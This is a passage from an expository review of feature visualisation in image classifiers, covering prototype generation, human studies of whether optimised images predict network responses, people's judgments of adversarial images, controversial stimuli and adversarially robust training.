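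Finding out how much the arms matter to the network's dumbbell class would require editing real photographs, and *Inceptionism* reports no such test. Nguyen and colleagues describe one in their survey, on a network that writes captions. Images optimised to produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches but no birds, which suggested a flaw. The researchers then removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned one, which confirmed the flaw.

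People also know that arms and dumbbells go together, but someone asked to draw a dumbbell would presumably leave out the arm. The label on a training photograph doesn't specify which part of the picture it refers to, so training doesn't particularly push a classifier to separate an object from its usual surroundings. Here the optimised image revealed a real difference between the network's category and the human one because the prior was too weak to hide it.

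### Images that resemble a class average inside the network

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, tried to make optimised images that qualify as prototypes. They define a prototype as an image that produces a very high logit for its class and activates the rest of the network much as natural images do. They were responding to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), which found that networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones.

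Their search starts with random pixels and adjusts them until no class has an advantage. It then raises the logit of the chosen class for 512 steps, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image. They evaluated the result with path similarity, a measure from Geirhos's group. For each layer, they averaged the activations produced by 100 photographs of a class, then calculated the rank correlation between this average and the activations of a single image. A high value means that the image and the photographs, on average, activate the same parts of the network most strongly.

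The table gives the mean over all layers and eleven ImageNet classes.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On this measure, the optimised images are more central than the photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow show their images side by side with those from an earlier method for three classes. Their images scored between 0.53 and 0.61, while the earlier method's scored between 0.22 and 0.33, lower than the average photograph of the wrong class.

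One reason for caution is that Tagade and Rumbelow partly optimised the measure they report. They tried 125 combinations of settings for the random shifts, rotations and scaling on the goldfish class, and kept the one with the highest path similarity. The result isn't circular, because goldfish was not among the eleven test classes and the settings also worked on a second network. The measure also has a narrow range. A photograph of something else scores 0.41, so most of the 0.50 for a matching photograph has nothing to do with the category. In both networks, the curves for matching and mismatched photographs stay close together until the last layers, and the optimised images score higher than natural ones in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. An optimised image could therefore gain much of its advantage from having very ordinary textures.

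The researchers also used the optimised images to predict ResNet-18's mistakes. The image for "academic gown" had a prominent light-skinned face, which suggested that the network would recognise gowns less reliably on darker-skinned people. In tests on about fifty photographs of each group, it recognised the gown in 72.5 per cent of those showing lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent of those showing darker-skinned people. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. A second prediction was better supported. The image for "mortarboard", a graduation cap, had a much less prominent face, which suggested that adding a face to a picture of a cap would push the network towards "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3 per cent without a face and 70.5 per cent with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

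Tagade and Rumbelow compared the images with averages inside the network that produced them. They didn't ask people whether the optimised malamute was a good example of a malamute, so none of this measures human typicality.

### Searching at several resolutions

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained recognisable pictures without a generator. They used CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into lists of 512 numbers. Their score measures how well the numbers for a picture match those for a phrase, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", so it is not quite a class score.

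The main idea is to write the picture as a sum of layers with different resolutions. The coarsest layer is a single colour for the entire picture, and the finest has 224 by 224 pixels. The search adjusts all layers together for only 100 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. It averages the gradients from three versions of CLIP. When the researchers compared parts of the method, a plain search over pixels produced only meaningless noise. Using the shifts, added noise and extra models produced some structure, but a coherent picture appeared only when they added the layers. The finished pictures have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs.

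This prior works differently from the penalty in the two-class example. The finest layer can still represent any image, including static, but the method changes which image the search reaches first. A coarse block receives the combined gradient of all the pixels it covers, so it changes quickly when thousands of pixels all need to become slightly bluer, while the contributions of pixel-sized static mostly cancel out. This probably explains part of why the method works so well, though Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory.

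Much of what appears in the pictures must come from CLIP, because the search produced recognisable versions of several national flags, and a preference for coarse structure can't supply details like the white cross of the Swiss flag. But the experimenters also steered the search. They subtracted a weighted match to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise words describing the subject tended to appear in the picture. For the flags they also added a match to "cohesive single subject", so those pictures may show one whole object because the experimenters asked for one.

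Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers and generators may learn similar representations and differ mainly in how we use them. Their pictures show that CLIP's features contain enough information to draw a volcano, which we couldn't have known from the static. But CLIP's score doesn't necessarily favour volcanoes over static, since the plain search also finds static that scores as an almost perfect match for the phrase. Fort and Whitaker themselves note that the images that fit a given text include both natural pictures and noise. Their suggestion that every such model has hidden generative abilities goes further than the evidence, because all of their text-guided pictures come from CLIP models, and some CLIP models were particularly bad at the task for no obvious reason.

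## Whether optimised images explain how a network treats photographs

An optimised image can show something people recognise without helping them predict how the network will respond to new photographs. For example, an image generator could turn a network's slightly stronger response to fur into a realistic dog, which would mislead people about which photographs the network responds to. Conversely, a picture of yellow and black stripes shows nothing in particular, but it may let someone predict quite well that the network will respond to a wasp. Until 2020, researchers mostly judged optimised images by how they looked. Since then, several groups have tested whether the images help people predict a network's responses.

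### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first experiments of this kind. They used GoogLeNet and asked about units inside the network instead of its classes. A unit here is the output of one filter, averaged over the whole picture. Classes would be a poor test because anyone who knows that a class is called "dog" can guess which photographs score highly without help.

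In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activates the unit very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. In two of the three conditions, the participant also saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The reference images were photographs from ImageNet in one of these conditions, and in the other they were optimised using a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in 2017.

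In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Without reference images they were close to guessing, so the optimised images helped a lot, but less than photographs did. With optimised images, participants were also less confident and took almost four seconds longer per answer. The result surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72 per cent with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. Participants who saw just one strongly activating image scored 64 per cent if it was optimised and 73 per cent if it was a photograph. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people.

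Olah's group had singled out some units as especially interpretable. Participants predicted the responses of these units only slightly better than those of randomly chosen units, and the difference could be due to chance. Ten participants are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a clear-looking image does not help people predict a unit's responses much more than an obscure one does.

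Photographs may have had an unfair advantage. If a unit responds to dogs' ears, the reference photographs and the correct answer will all show dogs, and a participant can match them without noticing the ears. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a network is to explain its responses to natural images. That is a fair reason to show people photographs, but it doesn't establish whether the participants learned what the unit responds to.

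### Covering part of a photograph

In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Matching whole photographs was no use, because both copies show the same thing. If the photograph shows a dog, for example, it helps to know whether the ears or the muzzle matter to the unit. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates the features that cause a response from those that merely accompany them in photographs, so optimised images should help with this task.

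The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed data from fifty of them for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Some of each | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs, blurred except for the key patch | 66 | 70 |
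| None | 60 | 62 |

All the reference images helped, but only slightly. Someone who knows nothing about the unit would be right 63 per cent of the time by choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible.

Photographs lost their advantage over optimised images once participants could no longer match one whole picture with another, which suggests that such matching accounted for part of that advantage. But the optimised images showed no advantage either, although the task should have favoured them. The task may have been too crude to reveal one, because the square had a fixed size and could easily cover an ear along with half the face. Even the people who designed the experiment never scored above 73 per cent. Results also differed a lot between units, with participants doing well on one that apparently responds to yellow and black and close to chance on many others.

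### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Networks larger than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, might be easier to understand, since networks trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two others had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

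Newer networks were no easier to understand. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Optimised images were less helpful for every network, and there were signs that their helpfulness declined as networks got better at classifying. The decline may partly reflect the search method, which researchers had developed for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel readjusted only its most important settings for each network. Optimised images from a robust version of ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes to its input, were clearly more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but still much less helpful than photographs.

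For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by having participants judge photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. A photograph at that level activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, but in a collection of 1.2 million, some 12,000 activate it even more. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimised images, and it also dropped sharply when they were photographs.

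This result is probably the strongest evidence against treating an optimised image as a prototype. People can compare a bird prototype with any bird, including poor examples. The optimised images helped people recognise only photographs at the very top of the range, and most photographs fall far below that. However, the experiment tested inner units, and class scores might give better results.

### More recognisable images

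Several groups have since tried to improve the images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes a set of real photographs, such as training photographs of the class, and searches for an image whose activations have the same spread of values, rather than one that maximises a score. An image with twenty muzzles would produce far more high activations than a photograph of one dog, so the search avoids it.

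VITAL's images are much more recognisable. CLIP assigned those made for ResNet-50 to the intended class 67 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for real photographs and 30 per cent for images from the best competing method. Even ResNet-50 recognised the intended class in only 21 and 29 per cent of the images from two older methods, although both methods had been raising that class's logit. VITAL also did best on all three tasks in a study with 58 people, who rated how well an image fitted a word, rated how well it matched photographs that activate the same unit, and described images in their own words.

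These tasks mainly measure whether an image looks meaningful, since people never have to predict the network's response to a new photograph. The images are also recognisable partly because of how they are made. An image with the same activation statistics as photographs of dogs will tend to look like a dog, even if the dog score depends on something else in those photographs. Görgün and colleagues address this for inner units by giving more weight to the activations that contribute to the unit's response, so grass shouldn't appear in the image for a unit that detects beaks.

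Researchers still draw conclusions from how the images look. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes images optimised for concepts such as "cat" and "pool table" in a network's inner layers. It calls them hard to interpret, but finds exaggerated features related to the concepts, "suggesting a degree of alignment". That may be so, but the reader knows in advance what each image is meant to show. Researchers are also still working on the underlying problem that inputs can excite a unit without resembling natural images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists this among the difficulties and proposes another method.

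### Following images through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues devised a test that needs no participants. If an optimised image of a cat explains how a network handles photographs of cats, they reasoned, the network should process the two in similar ways. They took ten random ImageNet classes and made ten optimised images for each, using GoogLeNet. At each layer they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, for three kinds of pairs:

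- two photographs of the same class, which gives the highest similarity one could hope for (call the average s₁)
- two photographs of different classes, which gives the similarity of any two photographs (s₀)
- a photograph and an optimised image of the same class (s)

They then rescaled the result for each layer:

normalised similarity = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

A value of 1 means that the network processes the optimised image like another photograph of the class, and 0 means that it processes it like a photograph of something else. If s₁ is 0.50, s₀ is 0.40 and s is 0.42, for example, the normalised similarity is only 0.2. (The researchers worked with a sample of pairs. GoogLeNet has 138 layers and sub-layers, and they estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years.)

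Most of the network processed the optimised images along very different paths from the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images, and suggest that this may be why people learn less from the optimised ones. They also show that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images misleading.

The conclusion seems a little too strong. Tagade and Rumbelow's images did far better on a similar measure, so the poor result may be due to one way of making the images. The measure also counts every activation in a layer equally, whether or not it affects the class score. A pencil drawing of a cat would presumably produce quite different activations from a photograph in the layers that respond to colour and texture, but it could still show which shapes matter.

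### How much a maximum reveals about a function

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. A search for the highest score finds one point of a function, and the rest of the function could look like almost anything. Take two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = min(1, 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
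| g(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, and they differ everywhere in between. Imagine that x describes a series of pictures that starts with a bus and ends with the optimised dog. A network that computes f gives the halfway picture a dog score of 0, while one that computes g gives it the full score of 1. Someone who has seen only the two end pictures can't tell which network they have, and whatever they guess for the halfway picture will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. (It doesn't matter that g is flat at the top. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ each have a single peak at x = 1, and they still differ by 0.998 halfway.)

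Geirhos and colleagues use a pair like f and g to prove a general theorem. Suppose a person knows a function's highest and lowest values and which inputs produce them, and uses some rule to predict its value for every other input. For any neural network and any such rule, there is a network with the same highest and lowest values at the same inputs for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the difference between those values. Predicting the midpoint everywhere is never wrong by more than that and doesn't require seeing the two images, so seeing them does not improve predictions in the worst case.

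A second theorem concerns an easier task, close to the one Borowski's participants had, in which a person judges whether the function's value for an input is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. No rule can guarantee the right answer for every input in this task either. Both results hold even if the person knows that the function never falls as its inputs rise. The images do determine the function if it is constant or a straight line in a single variable, but no image classifier is that simple.

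According to Geirhos and colleagues, the theorem is consistent with people being right 82 per cent of the time, because people's guesses may happen to suit the functions that networks learn from photographs. The theorem implies only that the same guesses would fail for other functions, and nobody yet has a way to tell in advance which kind of function they are dealing with.

The same reasoning applies to photographs. Two networks can respond identically to eighteen reference photographs and quite differently to the next one, yet participants who saw such photographs were right 92 per cent of the time. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it can't explain why optimised images are less helpful than photographs or show how useful those images are for the networks people train.

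The researchers looked for signs that simpler functions are easier to predict. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, they measured how sharply the search changed direction as it raised the unit's activation. People predicted a unit better if the first steps of the search ran fairly straight. The correlation between the angle of these turns and people's accuracy was −0.36. Over all 512 steps it shrank to −0.13, which could be chance, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

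### Optimised images as a source of hypotheses

In the first experiment, people did much better with optimised images than without them, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the images are useful for analysing networks. An image that is right more often than not can suggest what to test next, provided someone then tests it on photographs, as Tagade and Rumbelow did with graduation caps.

Görgün and colleagues offer a hypothesis that still needs such a test. They made images for the three inner units that matter most to ResNet-50's "pineapple" class, and these showed groups of fruit. Many of the training photographs show pineapples among other fruit, so the network may have learned to use the surrounding fruit as evidence of a pineapple. One could test this by removing the other fruit from some photographs and checking whether the pineapple score falls. If it doesn't, the hypothesis is probably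 wrong, even if the images seem to support it.

A test like this is also cheap, because it needs no participants. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that their method, which does use participants, would need more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000 to cover the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone.

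## Whether people can guess the labels networks give to strange images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described the static that AlexNet labels "robin" or "centipede" as totally unrecognisable to people, but researchers had rarely tested such claims on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled each image, warned them that its answers were sometimes surprising, and asked them to guess the label. Participants did better than chance on every kind of image, including the static. The strength of this evidence depends on which wrong labels they had to choose from.

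### Eight experiments

Four of the eight experiments used the same 48 images, which an evolutionary search had produced by raising AlexNet's class scores. One was a golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". In the first experiment, people chose between AlexNet's label and a foil, a wrong label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" because of colour alone, so the foil in the second experiment was AlexNet's own second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In the third, people chose from all 48 labels. A variant of the third experiment used the question "What is this?" and did not mention the machine.

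The fourth experiment showed people eight squares of static at once, along with a label and five photographs of the thing it named. They picked the square that best matched the label. The fifth used handwritten digits with enough altered pixels to make a network misclassify them, and people guessed which of the nine other digits the network had labeled each one as. The sixth used photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, which could make a network label a daisy "jaguar". The last used computer-rendered objects with misleading surface textures, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill". In the sixth and last experiments, people chose between the network's label and a random alternative.

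Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the last, which had 400. The table shows how many remained after exclusions. They mostly reported how many people and how many images scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later calculated the average agreement from the same data.

| Images and foils | Options | People | People above chance (%) | Images above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
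|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns, random foil | 2 | 185 | 98 | 94 | 74 | 50 |
| 48 patterns, second choice as foil | 2 | 181 | 91 | 71 | 62 | 50 |
| 48 patterns, all labels | 48 | 161 | 88 | 79 | 10 | 2 |
| 48 patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 174 | 90 | 81 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 squares of static | 8 | 167 | 81 | 100 | 29 | 12.5 |
| 100 altered digits | 9 | 164 | 89 | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| 22 photographs with a noise patch | 2 | 195 | 87 | 100 | 73 | 50 |
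| 106 rendered objects | 2 | 368 | 83 | 78 | 60 | 50 |

Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a reliable source of information about how machines classify images. Dujmović and colleagues think the same answers show weak agreement between people and networks.

### How little it takes to beat chance

With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of the people who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how many blindfolded people would pass this test. The probability of k matches is

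P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 48. This gives 36.4 per cent for no matches, 37.2 per cent for one, and so 26.4 per cent for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2 makes 45 per cent. The 88 per cent in the table is still well above that, but not one of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

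A similar thing happens with two options. Suppose that colour rules out the foil on 6 of 48 images, and that people guess at random on the other 42. They would get 6 + 21 = 27 right on average, or 56 per cent. One person's score has a standard deviation of √(42 × 0.25), or about 3.2 images, so the average over 185 people has a standard error of 0.24. Although everyone would be guessing on seven images out of eight, the group would score more than twelve standard errors above the chance score of 24, and about 78 per cent of its members would individually beat 24.

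This example can't explain the first experiment, in which people beat chance on 45 of the 48 images. But the foil in that experiment changed from person to person, so a crude cue could help a little with every image. If the cue ruled out 48 per cent of the foils and people guessed the rest of the time, they would be right 0.48 + 0.52/2 = 74 per cent of the time, which is the observed average. People would get the same score if they truly recognised about half of the images and guessed on the rest, so we can't determine from the average which happened.

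The second experiment is better evidence that people used more than colour, since bagels and pretzels are both golden and people still preferred AlexNet's first choice 62 per cent of the time. Dujmović and colleagues object that AlexNet gave its first choice a probability above 99 per cent, so people may not have found its second choice especially tempting.

In the 48-label experiments, participants chose the machine's label 10 per cent of the time, as would someone who could always narrow the list to ten labels and then guessed. Agreement varied between images, however. People mostly agreed with the machine about one image labelled "chainlink fence", which simply looks like a chain-link fence. Others had a relevant feature, such as the repeated rectangles in "computer keyboard". Dujmović and colleagues put agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone's figure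 of 79 per cent of images above chance implies that only ten were at or below it, probably because they counted any excess. With 161 people, four matches are already more than guessing predicts. The machine's label was the most popular human answer for only a quarter of the images, though it was among the five most popular for 63 per cent.

### Looking like a bagel

People agreed with AlexNet just as often when asked "What is this?" as when asked to guess what a machine would call the image, but the two questions probably measured the same thing. "What is this?" would probably be the stricter question if people could reject every label, since someone can guess that a machine would say "bagel" for the golden blob while being sure that it is a picture of nothing. But they still had to choose from 48 labels, and the instructions asked which one they would pick *if they had to*. Without a "none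 of these" option, the sensible answer to either question is whatever the blob most resembles.

Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. They doubt that their participants recognised most of the images in the stronger sense, or could have named them without a list. They also point out that a classifier cannot express this difference, because it too must pick from its labels. That is a good reason not to assume that a 99 per cent probability for "bagel" means the network has classified the image as an actual bagel rather than something that resembles one. For the same reason, the experiments are evidence that some of the features that raise AlexNet's bagel score also remind people of bagels, but not that people and AlexNet draw the same boundary between bagels and everything else.

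*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further question of whether people who could recognise such features would use them to categorise things themselves. For the patterned images, they seem not to. People can see a baseball's red stitching in a set of red lines, but they still wouldn't count the lines as a baseball.

### Other labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 people in each. In the first, people saw ten of the 48 patterns, each with the network's label and three alternatives. One group got random alternatives, and the other got alternatives chosen because they shared some visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labels "volcano", these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time with random alternatives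 and 28.5 per cent with similar ones, where chance is 25 per cent. The network had given its label a probability above 99 per cent with all thousand classes available, including the lighter and the lamp.

This is strong evidence that the patterns don't look like volcanoes in the way a photograph of one does, since people would easily choose "volcano" over "table lamp" for a photograph of Etna. It is consistent with the earlier result, because an orange curve has something in common with both a volcano and a table lamp.

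In the second experiment, 100 people looked at the five images Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for each class and picked the ones that looked most and least like a member of the class. New participants then chose a label for each picked image from four options, with the wrong labels drawn at random. They did far better than chance on the "most like" images and clearly worse on the "least like" images, although the network was equally confident about both. Some gap was expected, because the images had been selected for how much they looked like their class to people. But if the network's score for a class such as penguin depended on the features that make something look like a penguin to us, even the worst of the five images should have had some of those features.

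In the other experiments, the researchers looked for images on which people do no better than guess. People chose from ten labels, so chance agreement was 10 per cent. They agreed with the network on 26 per cent of the images made for ImageNet classifiers. For images made for a network that reads handwritten digits, agreement was close to chance, and for the static-like ones among them it was indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also made new static by following the gradient of AlexNet and of ResNet-18, and asked people which of three squares matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall and not reliably higher for any single image. The static that Zhou and Firestone had used was made by an evolutionary algorithm, and they mention that it often has a small object-like blob near the centre, which may be why people could match it.

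Zhou and Firestone had conjectured, roughly, that if an alteration is visible, works on several networks and fools classifiers as accurate as people, the altered image should tend to resemble its target class to people too. Dujmović and colleagues found 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose that label more often than chance when the foils were random, but slightly less often than chance when the foils were similar. The first result fits the conjecture only if "resemble" means no more than that people choose the label over random foils.

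The second result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the test was bound to produce low agreement. To find similar foils, the researchers had asked twenty people what they saw in each image and used their answers as a guide, so the wrong options described what people saw. One of the researchers had also removed every image that looked like its class. The result shows that people rarely find the network's label the best description, but it can't be used to estimate how often people and networks agree in general.

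Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. Their evidence that agreement is small, uneven and dependent on the foils is convincing. But these images can't establish the larger conclusion, because they are extreme cases that people never encounter, and the networks might still categorise ordinary photographs of bagels much as we do.

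### Changes too small to notice

Some alterations are nearly invisible. In a well-known example, faint noise added to a picture of a panda makes a network label it "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon there even in a forced choice, and suggested that limited eyesight was the reason rather than a difference in categories. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested alterations of this type and found that they do affect people, though very slightly.

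In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw an altered photograph and chose between its true class and the class that the alteration favoured. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval) than when the same alteration was turned upside down. The alterations were fairly strong, changing each pixel by up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, and might merely have covered up useful parts of the picture.

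Three further experiments, with nearly 400 people each, avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as people liked. No pixel differed from the original by more than a set limit, which ranged from 2 to 16 levels. In the most informative experiment, one version of an omelette photograph might raise a network's score for "cat" and the other its score for a different class, and people had to say which omelette looked more like a cat. This design rules out simpler explanations, such as a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed systematically when the question named the other class. Averaged over all the pixel limits, people's choices matched the network's scores 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

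With changes of at most 2 levels, people did so on 52 per cent of trials. A network that had played no part in making the alterations did so on 85.3 per cent. If we assume that every choice not determined by the alteration was a random guess, the alteration determined about 4 in 100 choices for people and 71 in 100 for the network. The effect on people was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.18. This is the usual measure of effect size, and here it is the excess over chance divided by the standard deviation between people. With 389 people, the test statistic is roughly 0.18 × √389, or 3.6, so the effect was still very unlikely to be due to luck.

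Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A last experiment gives some idea of which patterns, by comparing alterations from a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of it directly. People more often chose the self-attention version as the more cat-like one (d = 0.91). The self-attention alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people were more likely to choose the picture with stronger edges. So the limits of eyesight don't fully explain why people resist such images, since the alterations do affect their choices, though far less than the omelette does.

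### Images on which two models disagree

A different approach is to make two models compete and let people decide between them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that one model classifies as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. They gave each model a separate probability for every class, so that it could detect several digits or none, and followed the gradient from random noise to raise the score

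c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

If model A gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.05, while model B gives 3 a probability of 0.80 and 7 a probability of 0.10, the score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, which is 0.80. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so at least one model must be wrong.

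Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They could agree with neither model by giving every digit a zero, which removes the main weakness of the forced choice. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people, even when a classifier's training had included many pictures without digits.

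The results changed when one of the two models was generative, meaning that it picks the digit that makes the picture most probable. The search then almost always produced a digit that people could read, which was the one the generative model had detected. The model that predicted human ratings most accurately had a separate generative network for each digit.

Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment on small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and horses, with sixty people and seven models. The model that best predicted people's ratings was a hybrid, trained both to label images correctly and to give natural images a high probability. An ordinary classifier with the same architecture did worse. The difference in training may explain this, but the hybrid also had the advantage of adjusting each image in 20 small steps, to make it more probable, before classifying it. Two classifiers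 trained to resist small changes to the image came next, and on the controversial images alone they were about as good as the hybrid. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average did. An ordinary classifier did best on the unaltered photographs, so testing only those would have put a different model first.

The method also works for judgments of similarity. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, had people arrange pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces looked. They compared these judgments with six networks that had the same architecture but different training. No network clearly matched people better than all the others on randomly chosen faces, but a network trained on inverse rendering matched them best on pairs chosen to make the networks disagree. Inverse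 rendering means recovering the settings, such as face shape and lighting, that a graphics program used to draw a face. The study had only 90 participants, and the researchers warned that this network had trained on faces from the same program that made the test faces.

The warning was justified. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, repeated the comparison with 864 people and added faces turned to the side and photorealistic faces from a different generator. The inverse-rendering model was still among the best on the graphics program's faces, but a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best overall on the photorealistic ones. Across all the faces, these two tied with a network trained on ImageNet's object classes, and all six models predicted people's judgments much less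 accurately than other people's judgments did.

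## Classifiers trained to resist small changes to the image

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". Engineers can train a classifier to resist such alterations, mostly for security. After this training, the changes that still alter the classifier's answer tend to be ones that people can see and make sense of, which surprised the researchers who noticed it. Experiments with these robust classifiers provide the strongest evidence that a network's category can look right to people.

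### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives an image's correct label a low probability. Adversarial training uses the same loss, but measures it after the most damaging small change to each image. If x is a training image, y its label and δ a change to its pixels, the goal is

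min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The program first approximates the inner maximum by following the gradient, as in activation maximisation, but it raises the loss instead of a class score. Whenever the change to the image grows larger than ε, the program scales it back. After about seven steps, it works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It then repeats both stages with the next batch of photographs.

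The size ‖δ‖ is often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A common ε for ImageNet is 3. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, shifts each one by about 2 of 256 brightness levels. Another common rule limits the change to each number separately, for example to 8 levels.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a simple model to show why training a classifier to resist small changes discourages reliance on faint features. The label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time. There are also many faint features, each with an average equal to a small multiple of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and the multiple is 0.03. A single faint feature has the same sign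 as the label 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the faint features.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the average of the faint features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses it is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature moves just from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95 per cent of the time. Adversarial training produces the second classifier, which is almost five percentage points less accurate than the first on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their model. One that is right on 99 per cent of unaltered inputs can be right on at most 19 per cent of attacked ones.

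Some researchers argue that people ignore small changes to an image, so a network that also ignores them should be closer to human vision. This seems partly right, but the training only stops the network from relying on faint patterns, and a strong pattern can be just as foreign to the human category. For instance, if most photographs of horses had a blue sky, a robust classifier could still use the sky to identify horses, because no small change could remove it.

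### Recognisable images without an image prior

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for individual photographs as images showing which pixels affect the answer most. The images looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust ones they followed edges and other features that matter to people. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues then altered the photographs along the gradient by much more than the training had allowed, and the results often looked like members of another class. They called these experiments "only exploratory".

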